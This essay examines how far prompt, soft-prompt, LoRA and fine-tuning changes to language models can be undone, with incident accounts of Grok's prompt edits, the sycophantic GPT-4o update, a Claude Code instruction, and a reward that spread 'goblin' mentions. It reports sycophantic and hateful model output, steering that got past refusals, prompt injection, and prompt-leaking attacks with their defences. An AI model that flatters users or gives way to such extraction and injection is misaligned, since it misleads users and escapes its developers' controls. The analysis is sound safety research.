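An auditor who finds unwanted behaviour in an adapted model will usually want to undo the change that caused it. Ostermann and colleagues define reversibility as the extent to which someone can undo or adjust an adaptation without lasting side effects on the model. Their definition leaves out the people who used the model in the meantime, and it doesn't ask who has the power to undo the change. A developer who calls a change reversible could mean any of four things:

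- Someone can delete the artifact, such as the prompt or the LoRA file.
- The original behaviour then returns exactly.
- Someone can undo the effects that the changed behaviour has already had.
- Only authorized people can remove the artifact.

### Removing six kinds of change

A developer can easily remove a change that is kept separate from the original weights. Text prompts, soft prompts and prefixes leave those weights alone, so the developer can remove them by no longer supplying them. Some weight updates, such as a LoRA update stored in its own file, can also be kept separate. For a weight matrix W with input h, the program computes Wh + BAh, where B and A are LoRA's two thin matrices, and switching the update off drops the second term. Ostermann and colleagues rate LoRA and soft prompts as equally reversible.

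Developers often merge a LoRA update by storing W + BA in place of W, which saves computation. Someone who still has the LoRA file can later subtract BA, but the result may not match W exactly because of rounding. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, values are about 0.0078 apart just above 1 and about 0.0039 apart just below it. Adding 0.003 to a weight of 1 gives 1.003, which rounds back to 1. Subtracting 0.003 then gives 0.997, which rounds to 0.996 instead of returning to 1. Such errors may be too small to matter, but keeping a copy of the original weights avoids them.

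Full fine-tuning is also reversible if the developer saved a checkpoint, a copy of the weights from before the training. But restoring it discards everything the model has learned since, including the improvements.

| Method | How to remove it | Does the original behaviour return? | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text prompt | delete the text | yes | anyone who can edit the deployed prompt |
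| Soft prompt | stop inserting the vectors | yes | whoever runs the model |
| Prefix | stop loading the saved keys and values | yes | whoever runs the model |
| Detachable LoRA | switch it off | yes | whoever runs the model |
| Merged LoRA | reload the original weights, or subtract the update | exactly with the original weights, approximately by subtraction | whoever runs the model and has the original weights or the LoRA file |
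| Full fine-tuning | load the saved checkpoint | yes, but later improvements disappear too | whoever runs the model and has the checkpoint |

The "yes" entries assume that nothing else has changed. If a developer deletes a prompt in the middle of a conversation, the replies the model wrote under it are still in the context and can influence the next one. Rolling back the prompt also leaves shared memory and tuned sampling settings in place, and Wahi points out that a system can carry an exploit from one call to the next through either of these without any change to the weights.

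The table has no column for effects already caused because the entry would be the same in every row. Deleting a prompt or restoring a checkpoint can't undo the effects of advice that someone has already followed.

### Grok's system prompt

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. In 2025, changes to its system prompt (another name for the system message) caused it to misbehave badly at least twice.

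The first of these changes came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. According to a company statement in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, someone made an unauthorized edit that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. The problem lasted a few hours, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*, which notes that xAI did not explain how an unauthorized person had such extensive access.

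Whoever made the edit had bypassed xAI's review process, Engadget reported in *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The company promised further checks on employees' changes and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It also began publishing its system prompts on GitHub. xAI had also blamed an unauthorized change in February, after Grok briefly censored certain sources.

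In this case, the text was easy to restore but had also been too easy to change. Getting the same effect through the weights would have required a training run and a new model release, which would probably have involved more people. Changing weights doesn't inherently involve more people, though, because a company can require the same approvals for a prompt as for a model.

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, a code update accidentally restored outdated instructions. Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot, according to the company statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

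xAI looked for the cause by ablation, which means removing parts of the instructions and checking whether the behaviour changes. It blamed three passages, which told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging. It then deleted the outdated code. In The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, the company is reported as blaming the prompt and not the underlying model. That is only partly convincing, because none of the three passages mentions Hitler. The weights and the posts Grok was answering must have supplied the rest.

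The instructions still had effects after xAI removed them. Within days, people who asked the newer Grok 4 for its surname could get "MechaHitler" as an answer. The model had no surname, so it searched the web and found the meme about its predecessor's posts. Simon Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation and the prompt change in which xAI told Grok not to trust outside sources about its identity. xAI later added the words "even when asked" to the instruction not to search in these cases.

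An instruction deleted from one prompt may also remain in another. After the antisemitic posts, xAI removed from Grok 3's prompt a permission to make "politically incorrect" statements, but The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* describes a similar permission in Grok 4's prompt.

Publishing prompts helps outsiders catch such problems only if the published prompts are the ones the model receives. xAI has a public repository with prompts for its chat assistant and the bot on X, but Willison found in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the sentence about not being afraid to offend people never appeared in the repository's history. xAI was copying its prompts there by hand, and Willison recommended automating the updates.

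### Rolling back GPT-4o

OpenAI reversed a change to a model's weights when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

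The prompt was quicker to change, but OpenAI restored the old weights only a day later. Most of the delay was the time it took to notice the problem. OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway.

The two remedies also fixed different things. Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI said that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. Willison (2025), in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, found that the earlier prompt told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preferences. He could compare the two versions only because someone had extracted them from the model. OpenAI's account emphasizes the training more. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up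 and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI thinks this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI evidently didn't think a better prompt was enough, since it later replaced the weights.

The rollback was also less precise than deleting a sentence, because restoring the old weights removed several changes at once. These changes were meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data, and each had looked beneficial by itself.

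OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so some users had probably acted on the model's replies before the rollback. The only way to avoid such effects altogether is to stop a change before release. OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026).

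### One line in Claude Code

A mistake in a text prompt can go unnoticed for just as long. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code, its programming agent, to make the company's newest model less wordy. The instruction limited text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more detail. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of testing had found no loss of quality.

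After users complained about Claude Code, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. In one test, two models scored 3% lower with the new instruction. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April, four days after adding it. GPT-4o's sycophantic update also lasted about four days from full release to the end of the rollback.

Because the change was in text, Anthropic could test each line separately and remove only the one that did the damage. There is no comparable way to delete one sentence's worth of training from a fully fine-tuned model. Anthropic reset all subscribers' usage limits to compensate for the time users lost to this and two other faults.

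### People who shouldn't be able to remove it

Easy removal is a weakness when the change is a safety measure. Anyone who runs an open-weight model controls its context, so they can leave out a safety prompt or learned safety tokens. This takes no special skill or extra computing power.

Safety training in the weights takes more effort to remove than a line of text. Someone who wants to train it away needs examples of the behaviour it was meant to prevent and hardware that can compute gradients, and has to test that the model still works. Steering takes less effort because it can work without any training. It got past most refusals in experiments by Mishra and colleagues, even on a version of Llama 3 8B trained to resist such manipulation. Putting safety into the weights therefore stops people who would only delete a line of text, but it is a much weaker barrier to someone willing to run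 a small experiment.

With a closed model, the provider decides what goes into the system prompt, and users normally can't delete it. There are exceptions, such as a command OpenAI has published that lets users of Codex, its programming agent, remove certain style instructions. Outsiders can also add to the context. In August 2026, Grok repeated inflammatory text from users' profiles, including false accusations against Musk, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026).

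Users can often extract a hidden prompt even if they can't change it. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, tested 200 applications on each of six commercial platforms. They counted a leak if the developer confirmed it, or if the same text came out in at least seven of ten attempts and two researchers agreed that it was the prompt. Depending on the platform, 81% to 93.5% of the applications leaked their prompts. About 52% of the developers whose prompts leaked had included instructions against revealing them.

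A leaked prompt stays in place but becomes easier to get around. Of the leaked texts, 0.8% contained rules for resisting attacks, which an attacker could study to find requests the rules don't cover. Another 1.6% contained passwords or similar secrets. Every leak revealed enough of the instructions for a competitor to copy the application.

Replacing the text with a soft prompt reduces how much of the prompt leaks, but it also lowers the quality of ordinary answers. The team scored leakage on three open models from 1 to 10. Text prompts with added defensive wording scored between 5.3 and 7.1, and soft prompts between 1.1 and 2.0. On a similar scale, answer quality was 6.0 to 7.6 with the text and 4.0 to 5.3 with the soft prompts. The researchers attribute this loss to training on a limited set of examples, which can't cover everything a long system prompt specifies.

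They found a better compromise by keeping the text and adding a soft prompt just after the instruction not to reveal it. In successful attacks, the model had paid little attention to that instruction from the first word of its reply, so they trained the vectors to draw attention back to it. This leaked about as little as replacing the text with soft prompts and interfered less with ordinary use. It only partly solves the problem for an auditor, because the vectors are hard for both attackers and auditors to read.

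### When a prompt gets into the weights

Deleting a prompt no longer restores the original behaviour once a developer has trained the model on answers written under that prompt. Developers sometimes do this deliberately, to get the benefit of a long prompt without the cost of including it every time. In prompt distillation, a model with frozen weights θ₀ answers questions x with the prompt c in its context. The optimizer then trains a copy, with weights θ, to give the same answers with only the ordinary context c₀:

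choose θ to minimize E[KL(p(y | c, x; θ₀) ‖ p(y | c₀, x; θ))]

Suppose a model says "I don't know" to 10% of questions by default and to 40% when instructed to be cautious. If this behavior is successfully distilled into a copy of the model, the copy says "I don't know" to 40% of questions without the instruction, so removing the instruction no longer undoes the change. To get back to 10%, the developer has to restore the old weights or train the copy further.

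Something similar can happen by accident. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. ChatGPT had offered a "Nerdy" personality, a system prompt asking for playful language, and OpenAI had trained its models with a reward for following that prompt well. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward tended to favour answers that mentioned the creatures over answers to the same problem that didn't. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of those that mentioned goblins.

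OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion without it. The company also reused model-written answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and found many goblins and gremlins in the examples for a later model, GPT-5.5. It describes this as a feedback loop, in which a rewarded habit gets into the examples and the examples strengthen the habit. OpenAI doesn't say how much of the habit's spread came from the reward and how much from the reused answers.

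OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and the model then in use mentioned the creatures less often. But the Nerdy prompt had already helped to create a habit in the weights. GPT-5.5, which never had that personality, mentioned the creatures more often than its predecessor did without the prompt. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. In the meantime, it added an instruction to Codex that suppresses the mentions without changing the weights. Users can remove this instruction with the published command.

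Goblins are harmless and easy to search for. Other traits would be harder to filter out, because subliminal learning can pass them on through data that show no sign of them. It is safer to record which prompt produced each training example, so that a developer who later rejects the prompt can exclude all its outputs.

### When the model changes

A soft prompt may stop working when the model is updated, for the same reasons that it doesn't transfer easily between models. The developer has to test it again and usually retrain it. Prefixes and LoRA updates have the same problem, since they depend on the sizes and contents of particular layers.

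Text is more portable because any language model can take it as input. But a prompt optimized for one model keeps only part of its effect on another, as happened when GPT-4.1 mini was given prompts that GEPA had optimized for Qwen3 8B.

Anthropic says that each of its models behaves slightly differently, and that it spends time adjusting Claude Code before every release. As part of this work, it wrote the limit on answer length for Opus 4.7, which tends to be wordy. The limit also reached users of two older models and made one of them perform worse on the same test. Anthropic now tests every prompt change on each model separately, and tells its developers to restrict an instruction to the model it was written for.

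Restoring old instructions can also cause problems, as it did when an update brought back old instructions for Grok. Keeping an old prompt is not enough to restore old behaviour if the provider has retired the model it was written for. A developer who depends on a soft prompt needs to keep its training examples and tests as well as its vectors, because the vectors may be useless after the next model update.
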